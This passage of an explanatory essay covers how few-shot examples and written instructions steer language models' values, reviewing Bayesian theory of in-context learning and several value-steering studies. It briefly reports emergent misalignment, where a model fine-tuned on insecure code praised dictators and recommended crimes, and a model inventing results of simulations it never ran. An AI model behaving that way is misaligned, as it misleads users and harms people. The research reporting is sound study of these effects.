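The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of relevant features. Suppose ten yes-or-no features of a situation could affect how frank a reply should be, such as whether the person asked for an opinion, whether they are grieving, and whether anyone else is at risk. These features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of situation. A rule that assigns "frank" or "gentle" to each kind is one of 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Even 1,000 examples, each from a different kind of situation, would leave 24 kinds uncovered, and about 16.8 million rules would still fit the examples.

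Most of those rules are absurd, so what a learner takes from examples depends heavily on which rules it found plausible beforehand.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) theorize that a model learns from the examples in a prompt by inferring the hidden pattern they share, which they call a concept. Documents in the pre-training data tend to keep to one pattern, and a model predicts the next word better if it picks up that pattern early. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", a model that has inferred the concept will continue with "Polish".

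In Bayesian terms, with r for a rule (or concept) and E for the examples,

p(r | E) ∝ p(r) · p(E | r).

The prior, p(r), is how plausible the rule was before the examples. The likelihood, p(E | r), is how probable those examples would be if the rule held. Their product, rescaled so that the values for all the rules add up to 1, is the posterior, p(r | E). The reply y to a new request x then averages over the rules:

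p(y | x, E) = Σᵣ p(y | x, r) · p(r | E).

The claim is that a language model trained to predict text well enough will behave as if it calculated this, even though nobody programs it to.

Xie and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows without limit. One assumption is that the pre-training data included the intended concept. Another, called distinguishability, is that each example provides enough evidence against every rival concept to outweigh the noise from stringing unrelated examples together. Rules A and B fail this condition on the frank prompt because the four examples provide no evidence for one rule over the other.

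A weaker guarantee holds for concepts that the examples can't separate. They lead to similar predictions, so confusing them causes few errors. But this assumes that the new request resembles the examples, as another draft before another deadline would, so the guarantee doesn't cover the story already sent in.

The team also trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes more generally that the prior over tasks determines what a model can infer from a few examples.

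### Working through the frank prompt

Suppose rules A and B are the only candidates, with invented priors of 0.7 and 0.3. When the person can still act, a frank reply has a probability of, say, 0.95 under both rules. After four such examples, the products are 0.7 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.570 for A and 0.3 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.244 for B. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are again 0.7 and 0.3. The result is the same after any number of such examples, because each one multiplies both products by 0.95.

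A further exchange can show the assistant replying gently after the story has already gone to the judges. If a gentle reply has a probability of 0.05 under A and 0.8 under B, the products are 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 for A and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for B, so the posterior for B is 0.24 / 0.275 ≈ 0.87. The last column below gives the chance that the model is blunt with the next person who can no longer act.

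| Examples in the prompt | Rule A | Rule B | Chance of a blunt reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | 72.5% |
| 4 frank | 0.70 | 0.30 | 72.5% |
| 1,000 frank | 0.70 | 0.30 | 72.5% |
| 4 frank, 1 gentle | 0.13 | 0.87 | 29.5% |
| 4 frank, 2 gentle | 0.01 | 0.99 | 20.7% |

One well-chosen example does more here than 996 extra frank ones, but the result also depends on B's prior probability. If the prior had been 0.03, one gentle example would have raised B's probability only to about 0.33, and a second would have been needed to reach 0.89. If the prior had been zero, no number of examples would have raised it.

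### How well does this describe real models?

Some of the predictions hold up well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers to questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The answers matched one of five personas, such as a narcissist or someone who thinks life has no meaning. The team modelled the log odds that the model would answer in character as

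b + γN^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples, b reflects the prior, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α discounts later examples. As the formula predicts, the answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. Predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's actual behaviour at 0.98. (The experiments also varied a second method, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity, and the correlation covers both.)

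The discount departs from the simple theory, in which each independent example adds the same amount of evidence. If α were 0.5, 100 examples would count as only ten. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than individual responses, and it has enough adjustable numbers to fit many S-shaped curves.

A good fit doesn't single out the Bayesian explanation either. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a Bayesian curve with three others on small models trained on the kind of artificial text that Xie and colleagues used. When the team fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data and predicted the rest, the Bayesian curve had the smallest error, about 4.9% of the average value, against 6.2% to 11.4% for the others. But all four curves fit almost equally well when the team used all the data.

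Order sensitivity is harder to reconcile with the theory. An ideal Bayesian learner would ignore the order of independent examples, because it multiplies their likelihoods and a product is the same in any order. The swings that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3 are far from that ideal. Even Xie and colleagues' models, trained on text built to fit the theory, varied by 10 to 40 points when the team rearranged four examples.

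Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement by giving models 50 coin flips and having them invent more. An ideal Bayesian learner's forecast for a later flip should, on average, equal its forecast for the next one, because flips it invented contain no new information. Most models roughly met this requirement over 25 invented flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but over 100 the forecasts drifted more often. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their data was deliberately simple and their models are now old, so this is better evidence against the strict theory than against the looser idea that models combine a prior with evidence. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) is similarly cautious about the original proof, which it says does not guarantee that ordinary prompts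 produce Bayesian inference.

Newer models can do the arithmetic when they can reason or run code before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on invented families of proteins. The models were given the prior for each family, formulas linking the families to hidden attributes and the attributes to measurements, and the results of up to six experiments. They had to work out how probable each result was under each family. Without reasoning, their final probability for the correct family was over 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, their posteriors were almost exact in the simpler version of the task. In a harder version, the probability of a result under each family had no exact formula and had to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of simulations it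 had not run, but it matched the ideal Bayesian once it could run code.

Filbry and colleagues' prompts listed every hypothesis, with its prior and the formulas needed to test it. Four frank replies don't include such a list, so the model would have to supply the candidate rules itself. The replies also lack the information needed to choose between rules A and B, whether or not real models are Bayesian. Even a model that reasoned perfectly from the four examples would still end up at 0.7 and 0.3.

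### Choosing examples where the rules disagree

An operator with room for thousands of examples can waste nearly all of them on cases where every plausible rule gives the same answer. It is better to choose cases where the rules conflict and to change one thing at a time. The same story before and after the deadline makes a good pair because only the chance to act differs. A eulogy delivered last week would be a worse choice for the gentle example because it fits both rule B and a rule of being gentle with the bereaved.

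Showing the effect of each of ten features on its own would take only 11 examples, a starting case and ten variants that each change one feature. But features can interact. For example, perhaps the assistant should be gentle when it is too late to act, unless someone else is about to make the same mistake. Checking all 45 pairs of features would take another 45 examples, and the operator would first have to guess which ten features matter.

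The operator may also have no settled answer. Millière describes few-shot prompting as approximating a true mapping from inputs to outputs, and for translation it is reasonable to assume that something close to one exists. But an operator who wrote four frank replies may never have considered how to respond to a story already submitted to judges. In that case there is no intended rule yet for the model to miss, and the operator has to decide what the rule should be to write a fifth example.

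Restraint is particularly hard to demonstrate. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning Norms from Stories* that people teaching values by demonstration find it difficult to give good examples of *not* doing something. None of the frank prompt's four exchanges, for example, shows the assistant holding back a criticism.

Frazier and colleagues propose starting with a better prior. They used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Goofus behaves badly in everyday situations and Gallant behaves properly. After fine-tuning on half of 1,387 sentences from the comic, their best model correctly classified 90.8% of the other half as proper or improper behaviour, up from 61.4%. The team acknowledges that the comic teaches American values, and they excluded strips from before 1995 because social conventions had changed. A prior learned this way is useful only where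 its values match the operator's.

Current models have trained on far more stories than that, which is probably why a few examples often work so well. A model is unlikely to infer that it should be frank only about documents with a Friday deadline. The realistic danger is that the examples fit more than one rule that sensible people hold, like A and B, and the model's prior may favour one the operator didn't mean.

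### Would a written rule settle it?

For this particular ambiguity, an instruction works better than examples. The operator can write "Be frank when the person can still act on it," and that one sentence separates A from B, which 1,000 frank examples couldn't do.

But the words of the rule also need interpreting. The writer whose story has gone to the judges could revise it for another competition, so in a sense they can still act. Someone who signed a lease yesterday may have a week to cancel. Broad words are even harder to interpret. If a rule forbids "harm", does it forbid telling someone who has had 40 rejections that their letter is weak, or is it more harmful to let them send it again? Defining harm would settle some of these cases, but the definition would need interpreting too. Frazier and colleagues argue more generally that there are endlessly many ways to go wrong, so a capable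 enough agent could defeat the purpose of a set of rules without breaking any of them.

A rule and examples can each partly fill gaps left by the other. The operator can use the rule to tell the model that the chance to act is what matters, and a pair of examples to show that a possible future competition doesn't count. Explaining why timing matters might also help with cases that neither the rule nor the examples cover.

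### Lessons nobody intended

A model may also infer more than the examples were meant to teach. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, example answers to some statements led the model to answer new statements in the same character, and the change could be abrupt once the prompt had enough examples. A model given four blunt replies might similarly infer that it should play a harsh critic and become dismissive in other ways. That is a guess, because the experiments drew the new statements from the same collection as the examples, so they did not test whether a persona spreads to unrelated behaviour.

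Fine-tuning provides clearer evidence of such spreading. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an effect discovered in 2025, in which a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code starts praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappears when the training data presents the same code as material for a security course, which gives an innocent reason for writing it.

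The paper traces the broad effect to a pattern of internal activity that existed in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during training cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, which fits the idea that the examples gave more weight to a character the model had already learned. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad effect stronger. A Bayesian might expect this, since a rule about one subject is less able to explain bad behaviour in several.

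Good examples can also mislead a model. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved responses in one domain increased misbehaviour in a related domain, across three pairs of domains and four models. The increase was mostly confined to the related domain, so general tests of alignment may miss it, according to the paper.

So fine-tuning on the four frank exchanges, or on 4,000 more like them, would leave rules A and B just as hard to tell apart as prompting with them does. Training may convey values better for other reasons, but the ambiguity of examples isn't a reason to prefer it. With either method, the operator would have to test the neighbouring cases directly, starting with the story already with the judges.

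## How reliably can a prompt change a model's moral judgments?

A prompt can easily make a model sound as if it holds a given value. It is harder to show that the model's judgments have also changed, or that the change would persist if the question were slightly reworded. Most experiments on this use written instructions, and only a few use examples.

### Naming a value

Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, tested a very simple instruction by having a 13-billion-parameter model continue 1,000 everyday dialogues, with no examples in the prompt. The baseline instruction was only to give a short response. The test instruction was to give a short response that aligned with a named value, taken from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. These are benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power,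 security, conformity and tradition.

A classifier, which is a second model trained to detect values in text, then looked for the named value before and after the reply. For each value, let G be the number of dialogues that gained it, R the number that kept it, L the number that lost it, and N the number that lacked it throughout. The raw score is

S = G + R − L − 0.5N,

rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. Averaged over the ten values, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.83. The table gives some of the results, with the share of dialogues in which the classifier found the value after the reply.

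| Value | Found, baseline | Found, value named | Score, baseline | Score, value named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 36.7% | 84.2% | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Achievement | 53.5% | 92.5% | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Benevolence | 57.9% | 77.9% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Universalism | 78.9% | 92.5% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Conformity | 41.2% | 51.4% | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Scores rose for all ten values, and least for conformity. Universalism rose only a little more, but it started near the maximum and gained about two thirds of the points it could still gain, while conformity gained less than a fifth. Abbo and Belpaeme suggest that conformity may be too abstract, or too dependent on social context, to come across in a short reply.

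The classifier is a weak point of the experiment. On a test set with known answers, its F1 score was 0.66, where 1 would mean no missed values and no false alarms. It might also count a reply as traditional because it mentions "our family traditions", even if the advice in it is not. So the experiment is good evidence that naming a value changes what a model talks about, at least for one older model, but weaker evidence that it changes the model's judgments.

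### Describing a person who holds the value

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) used a slightly longer instruction. They told the model to imagine being a person who greatly values power, for example, and then described what such a person cares about. They asked seven instruction-tuned models more than five million questions, mostly from established psychological questionnaires.

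In Schwartz's theory, the ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, tend to go together in the same person, and opposite ones conflict. Yehudai and colleagues checked whether prompted models reproduced this pattern. They combined answers from models prompted with different values into a simulated population, calculated how strongly each pair of values went together, and drew the values as points on a map, with compatible ones close together. They then rotated and resized the map to fit the human one as closely as possible. A perfect fit would score 1, and the models averaged about 0.8.

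Each prompt described a single value, but answers about the other nine also shifted in roughly the pattern seen in people, so the models did more than repeat a word from the prompt. Models prompted with values such as tradition and security also agreed with conservative statements more often than models prompted with values such as self-direction. But the descriptions came from Schwartz's own theory, and the models' training data probably included a good deal about it. The pattern may therefore partly reflect knowledge of how people with those values fill in questionnaires.

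One of the tests was closer to few-shot prompting. Instead of the description, the model received a 40-item values questionnaire completed by a model prompted with the value, and had to infer the value from the answers. The correlation between the model's links between values and behaviour and the human ones averaged 0.59 with the description, 0.42 with the completed questionnaire and 0.56 with both.

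The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire (0.68) than with the description (0.66), but Qwen3 235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that stronger models make better use of implicit information about values. Qwen3 235B doesn't fit that conclusion well, since it was the largest model in the study and had the highest average score in the main behaviour tests. It seems that operators have to check whether each model can infer a value from examples.

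### Does naming values improve moral judgment?

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested judgments more directly. They gave 12 open models, with 3 billion to 123 billion parameters, questions from four collections of moral scenarios. Each question had two possible answers, such as supporting or opposing an action, and accuracy meant agreement with the answer recorded in the collection. All the prompts were instructions without examples. Compared with a prompt that asked only for a verdict, accuracy changed as follows:

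- Asking for reasoning before the verdict added 3.6 percentage points.
- Asking for reasoning based on Schwartz's values and care ethics, a theory that stresses empathy and duties within relationships, added 3.7.
- Asking the model to reason from first principles, meaning from basic premises and definitions, added 7.3.

Together, the values and the ethical theory therefore added only 0.1 points to what the model gained from reasoning alone. The best prompt named no particular value. It seems that these models benefited mostly from working through the scenario and that which ethics they used hardly mattered.

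The team's method of choosing care ethics supports the same conclusion. They tried 32 combinations of four value systems and eight ethical theories on two of the models. Schwartz's values with care ethics had the highest average accuracy, at 62.7%, while another psychological theory combined with an ethics of rules and duties got 62.3%. Since the standard deviations were 6 to 7 points, the choice between them was close to arbitrary. The trials also used the same four collections as the final comparison, which may have slightly inflated the winning combination's score. The same applies to first-principles reasoning, which the team picked from six strategies.

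Chakraborty and colleagues say their results confirm that prompt structure is central to moral decisions, citing in part a statistical model that explains 92% of the variation in accuracy. But that statistical model also includes which language model answered and which dataset the question came from, and those two factors could easily account for most of the 92%. The paper is also inconsistent about model size, reporting in one place that small and medium models gained disproportionately from structured prompts and in another that larger models gained more.

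### Matching the spread of human opinion

A single recorded answer is a poor standard where people disagree. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) instead used the share of people who find an action acceptable as the target. They collected conflicts that Reddit users had posted for others to judge, had a language model retell them, and kept those the model no longer recognised as coming from that forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 each. In one dilemma, a 20-year-old supervisor files a formal complaint against her 16-year-old sister, a new cashier, over a receipt rule the girl didn't know about.

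The team collected as many replies from a model as there were human judgments, and calculated

Δ = |share of people who answered "acceptable" − share of replies that did|.

Without any guidance on values, the best GPT models were off by about 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of different models was off by 22. When the models were told to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender, they did slightly worse than the plain GPT models. The errors were largest on the most contested dilemmas, where models tended to give the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

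The models also justified their verdicts with fewer values. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 kinds, such as autonomy and punctuality. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the values models mentioned, but only 35.2% of those people mentioned. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the values models mentioned.

Their remedy gives the model a different moral profile for each reply:

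1. The software counts how often people mention each of the 60 values, across all dilemmas and within each topic.
2. For each topic, it draws a set of probabilities that stays fairly close to the overall frequencies.
3. For each reply, it uses those probabilities to draw a profile, in which the chosen values have weights between 0 and 1.
4. The model judges the dilemma according to that profile and explains its verdict.

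The paper's main text gives the three most important values as an example of a profile, but its printed prompt tells the model that it has weights for all 60. The method uses no worked examples. The average gap fell from the panel's 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on contested dilemmas. The ten most common values now made up 51.3% of mentions. Profiles built from six broad moral categories brought no improvement, so the finer list seems to matter.

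The result for contested dilemmas is less impressive than it looks. When between 50% and 60% of people agree, a method that splits its verdicts evenly will be about 5 points off on average, whatever the dilemma is about. Varying the profiles may simply have made the verdicts vary. The overall figure is better evidence, because an even split would miss by about 25 points across the whole dataset. Still, both figures are surprisingly low for so few replies. A fair coin flipped 32 times will miss an even split by about 7 points on average, so even a perfect method is unlikely to average within 5.

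The profiles also came from explanations in the same dataset, and Russo and colleagues describe no separate set of dilemmas for testing. Any overlap probably raised the method's scores only a little, since the profiles depended on a dilemma's topic, not its particular verdicts. A more practical problem is that someone who asks for advice usually gets one reply, so a method that matches a crowd's opinions over 32 replies can still give that person whichever view the software happened to draw.

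### Survey answers as examples

Few studies have used examples to change a model's values. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2024) put five answers from the World Values Survey in the prompt before a new question. The survey asks people in dozens of countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. Each of the 237 questions had two options, such as "important" or "unimportant", and each example gave the majority answer in the target country. In one prompt, the examples expressed confidence in the courts and the police but none in the press, the banks or parliament. When asked about the government, the model now answered that it had no confidence, the majority view.

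The baseline was the same model without examples. Choenni and Shutova took ten replies to each question and kept the questions with at least one reply that differed from the national majority. For Llama 3 8B and American values, that was 117 questions. They then added the examples and counted how many questions got better or worse:

| Model | Target country and language | Better | Unchanged | Worse |
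|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | United States, English | 73% | 9% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | United States, English | 70% | 17% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | United States, English | 70% | 14% | 16% |
| CommandR 35B | United States, English | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Romania, Romanian | 76% | 7% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | Romania, Romanian | 59% | 8% | 33% |

The examples usually helped, and when they did, they most often removed 80% to 100% of the error. Some improvement would have happened without them, because a question that got one wrong reply out of ten may well get none on a second try. The study didn't rerun the questions without examples to measure how often this happens. Such chance variation can't explain the larger corrections, but it does make the 73% figure somewhat too high.

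Llama 3 did best when the examples were chosen from the whole survey for the letters and words they shared with the question, and worse when they were chosen at random. A closely matched example often shows the country's opinion on a related topic, such as its view of family just before a question about friends. This is a sensible way to use examples, but it requires someone to have already asked people in that country nearly the same question.

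In a follow-up test, Llama 3 explained its new answers. It often cited a relevant pattern, such as a generally favourable view of immigration, but occasionally it reported agreeing because the earlier answers had agreed. These explanations may not reflect how the model arrived at its answers. Copying earlier agreement resembles the majority-label bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, and it could make a model's values look different when only its tendency to say "agree" had changed.

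The target is also cruder than the one Russo and colleagues use. If 55% of people in a country hold a view, a model counts as fully aligned only when it expresses that view every time. Choenni and Shutova acknowledge this and suggest that a model should perhaps be less certain where people are divided.

### Examples that a group agrees on

Similarity search takes no account of whether a group cares about an example. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Spica*, added two measures that do. Their system stores requests together with several possible responses and each group member's ratings of those responses. Write r(p, x, y) for person p's rating of response y to request x. Then

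stability(x) = − average over y of the variance of r across people

contrast(x) = average over p of the variance of r across responses.

Stability is highest, at 0, when everyone in the group gives the same ratings. Contrast is high when individuals strongly prefer some responses to others. The following ratings, from an invented group of three people using a scale of 1 to 5, show why both are useful:

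| Request | Frank reply | Gentle reply | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story before the deadline | 5, 5, 4 | 1, 2, 1 | −0.22 | 2.83 |
| Story after the deadline | 5, 1, 3 | 1, 5, 3 | −2.67 | 2.67 |
| Choice of font | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |

Contrast is nearly the same for the two stories, though the group agrees about one and is split over the other. Stability alone would favour the question about fonts, on which nobody has a preference. Combining contrast and stability with similarity favours the story before the deadline, where the group has a clear norm.

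Chen and colleagues collected input from 544 people in four demographic groups and had 120 people rate a base model's answers. Their method raised ratings by 0.053 points on a five-point scale compared with choosing examples by similarity alone. The largest gain for any group was 0.16 points, and the statistically significant gains were among traditionally disadvantaged groups. These gains are small, but the new method produced answers that all four groups preferred, whereas similarity search had helped only some of them. Suiting everyone's combined preferences didn't require group-specific measures.

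When people had rated actual responses, the best prompts showed several responses of contrasting quality rather than just the favourite. Such contrasts may make restraint easier to demonstrate. For example, a prompt for frank advice could include a needlessly cruel reply to the café owner and mark it as poor.

Chen and colleagues' method gives priority to cases on which a group agrees, so a request about something the group is split over will tend to bring up examples about something else. An operator can use the method to convey a norm the group already has, but not to find out what the group should think about a disputed matter such as a family secret.

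### Changing the order or the wording

Few studies have directly tested how example order affects answers to value-laden questions. Choenni and Shutova did so with Llama 3 8B and American values. They shuffled the five examples before each reply, and the model's answers still improved on 73% of the questions. They conclude that the method is not very sensitive to order.

The test can't fully support that conclusion, because it mixes the orders. If one order led the model to answer correctly and another led it to answer wrongly, the ten replies to a question would include both kinds of answer, and the question could still count as improved. Measuring order sensitivity would have required testing each order separately. Nobody seems to have published such a test for moral dilemmas, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The large swings on film-review sentiment tasks and the smaller ones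 in newer models are only a rough guide to it.

Researchers have studied wording and format more closely. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions, with answers on a four-point scale, to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only the presentation, either listing the options in reverse or asking for an option's number instead of its words. Neither change should affect the answers of someone with a settled opinion.

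All five models changed some of their answers. The team converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with the standard deviation between 15 countries, which was 0.114, or about a third of one step on the four-point scale. Format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. A researcher could therefore find that a model's views resemble one country's, then reverse the list of options and find that they resemble another's. The standard deviation between countries is fairly small because national averages hide most of the disagreement within each country, but it is the right comparison for anyone who wants to match a model to a country.

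The answer options can also make a model appear to hold a value. An earlier study made models choose between outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria, and reported consistent preferences. When Khan and colleagues let a model answer that it was indifferent, that study's main findings did not hold up.

Khan and colleagues also tried to steer models towards particular cultures and found that even optimised prompts produced erratic answers, unlike those of people from any culture. Choenni and Shutova reported better results, but by an easier standard. They counted any move towards the majority answer on a question with two options, whereas Khan and colleagues wanted answers on a finer scale to match a country's. A prompt could often meet the first standard without meeting the second.

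Yehudai and colleagues describe other evidence on consistency as mixed, and cite Moore, Deshpande and Yang's *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?* (2024) among the work on it. At a minimum, a result from one wording of a moral question shouldn't count for much. An operator who compares two prompts should put every test question in several forms, because switching prompts may change the answers less than changing how the options are listed.

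### What a model says and what it does

Most of these experiments measured what models say about values, or which option they pick in a survey. Even the behaviour tests in Yehudai and colleagues' study were mostly questionnaires, with items on how likely the model would be to give to a charity or how often it would do certain everyday things. The test closest to an actual choice was a game in which a player can keep money or give some to charity. People's answers to such questions predict their conduct imperfectly, and there is little reason to expect the answers of a model playing a role to predict its conduct any better.

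*The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared how persona prompts affect models' answers to personality questionnaires and their behaviour. The prompts gave models a persona with a particular trait, either agreeableness or self-regulation. The models then completed questionnaires and carried out tasks meant to show the same traits in behaviour. The study used logistic regression to estimate from a model's results whether it had received the persona. The questionnaire answers reliably indicated the persona, but most of the estimates for behaviour were not statistically significant.

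This doesn't prove that personas have no effect on behaviour. A non-significant result can come from a small effect or a noisy task, and the tasks may not capture the traits well. *The Personality Illusion* also tested personality traits rather than moral values, and it used written personas rather than examples. Examples of conduct might carry over to behaviour better, because they show the model what to do instead of telling it what kind of person to be, but the paper didn't test this. Choenni and Shutova used survey answers that stated opinions, and they caution that their method would be useful in practice only if it also changed replies in which cultural values are implicit.

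An assistant given such a prompt can therefore answer a questionnaire about honesty well and still flatter users. Asking it how much it values candour would tell an operator little about whether the frank prompt works. A better test would be to send it a weak cover letter from someone who is plainly hoping for praise.

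## What happens when a prompt asks for several conflicting values?

A list of values doesn't specify which one should give way when they conflict. Suppose a system prompt calls for replies that reflect both tradition and stimulation, which in Schwartz's theory means excitement, novelty and challenge. A user writes that it is her turn to lead the prayers at her family's annual New Year gathering at her grandmother's house, but a friend has just offered her a place on a boat crossing the Atlantic, leaving on 30 December. She asks whether she should go. Staying would reflect tradition, while sailing would offer stimulation. The prompt allows the model to recommend either, suggest sailing next year, or praise both options without choosing.

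If a prompt asks for conflicting values without ranking them, the response depends on the model's own leanings, which are hard to predict from how it describes its values. Schwartz's circle of values places conflicting values, such as tradition and stimulation, on opposite sides. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) derived 12 conflicting pairs from the circle and tested ten models on scenarios built on them. All ten gave tradition a higher relative priority in the scenarios than in a values questionnaire, and nine gave conformity a lower one.

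### Values that drop out of the reply

In *PICACO*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a broader problem that they call the instruction bottleneck. When one prompt names several values, models tend to neglect some of them. Conflict between the values can make this worse, but the problem can occur without it. Their method is mainly for values that a single reply could satisfy together, such as benevolence and security.

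Models also struggle to follow many instructions at once when the instructions have nothing to do with ethics. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models up to 12 requirements at a time, each of which a program could check. With eight requirements, the models met any given one about 41% of the time but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. If the failures were independent, the second figure would be about 0.08%, so they must cluster, presumably because some models and some combinations do much better than others. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews similar findings and reports that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt brought compliance back to 90–100% in many cases. Repetition might help with values too, though it is harder to check whether a response reflects a value than whether it contains a keyword.

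### How PICACO rewrites an instruction

PICACO searches for a better-worded instruction for a given set of values. It starts from a simple one and improves it as follows:

1. The target model answers 50 requests, with the current instruction and three example conversations in its prompt. The examples come from a set of eight that GPT-4o drafted and the team revised.
2. GPT-4o-mini scores each answer for each value. An encoder also compares the answer with a reference text about the values, to detect copied wording.
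3. For each request, the software keeps the ten answers that express the values best with the least copying.
4. A model, usually the target model itself, sees four earlier instructions of varying quality and writes a new one. It does this 15 times.
5. The software keeps the instruction that makes the good answers most likely, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this takes about 1.5 million generated responses and costs roughly $250 per set of values.

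The formal goal is to find the instruction that maximises a quantity called total correlation. For a request x, a response y and a set V of values v₁ to v_K, it is

TC = Σₖ I(vₖ; y | x) − I(V; y | x),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The first term rewards responses that reveal each value individually. The second subtracts what the response reveals about the whole set, which is meant to reduce redundancy and conflict between the values. Since the software can't calculate either term directly, it maximises an approximation:

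β Σₖ E[log q(vₖ | x, y)] − E[log c] + E₀[log c].

Here q is the probability that the scoring model assigns to a value, and β is a weight. E averages over responses written with the instruction, and E₀ over responses written without it. The copying score is c = 1 + sim(s, y) − sim(x, y), where s is the reference text, x is the user's request, and y is the response. The score is high when the response resembles the reference text more than the request.

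The first part rewards balance between values. If two values get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the logarithms sum to log 0.09. If both get 0.5, the sum is log 0.25, which is higher. The second part penalises replies that recite the reference text. The third offsets this penalty for whatever copying the model would do anyway.

As written, though, that third part depends only on responses generated without an instruction, so it is the same for every candidate instruction, and removing it shouldn't change which one is chosen. Yet when Jiang and colleagues removed it, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on one set of values fell from 3.79 to 3.69. That drop is probably due to chance, and it is about as large as PICACO's biggest lead over the best competing method.

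### What the better instructions achieved

Jiang and colleagues tested five sets of values, with 800 requests for each. A "Confucian" set combined benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. A "modern liberal" set combined universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation, though the team concedes that linking liberalism to hedonism may oversimplify. The other three sets covered four aspects of helpfulness, four of harmlessness, and all eight together.

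They compared PICACO with nine other prompting methods, including URIAL and OPRO, an earlier method that also rewrites instructions repeatedly. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5. For the Confucian and liberal sets, the team lowered the scores of replies with little relevance to the request, because some replies just named the values. The main results for three of the sets were:

| Model and value set | No instruction | Plain instruction | Best of the nine | PICACO |
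|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Confucian | 3.41 | 3.31 | 3.71 | 3.79 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, liberal | 2.66 | 2.73 | 3.04 | 3.14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, helpful and harmless | 3.89 | 4.08 | 4.29 | 4.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Confucian | 3.29 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, liberal | 2.67 | 2.65 | 3.03 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpful and harmless | 3.98 | 3.98 | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Confucian | 3.44 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.79 |
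| Gemini 1.5 Flash, liberal | 2.72 | 2.92 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, helpful and harmless | 3.88 | 3.93 | 4.30 | 4.32 |

PICACO always scored higher than using no instruction, by up to half a point, and it was first or close to first in every row. But its lead over the best alternative never exceeded 0.1. URIAL beat it with Llama on both sets of Schwartz values, and a plain instruction beat it with Gemini on the Confucian set.

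The ranking also depends on the judge. On Gemini's replies for the liberal values, GPT-4o scored PICACO above a plain instruction with step-by-step reasoning (3.25 to 3.17), but a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored it well below (2.88 to 3.34). Three human raters scored a tenth of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies for the two Schwartz sets and narrowly ranked PICACO first of five methods.

The averages conceal which values the model neglected. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for each value, before any reduction for relevance, were:

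| Value | No instruction | Plain instruction | PICACO |
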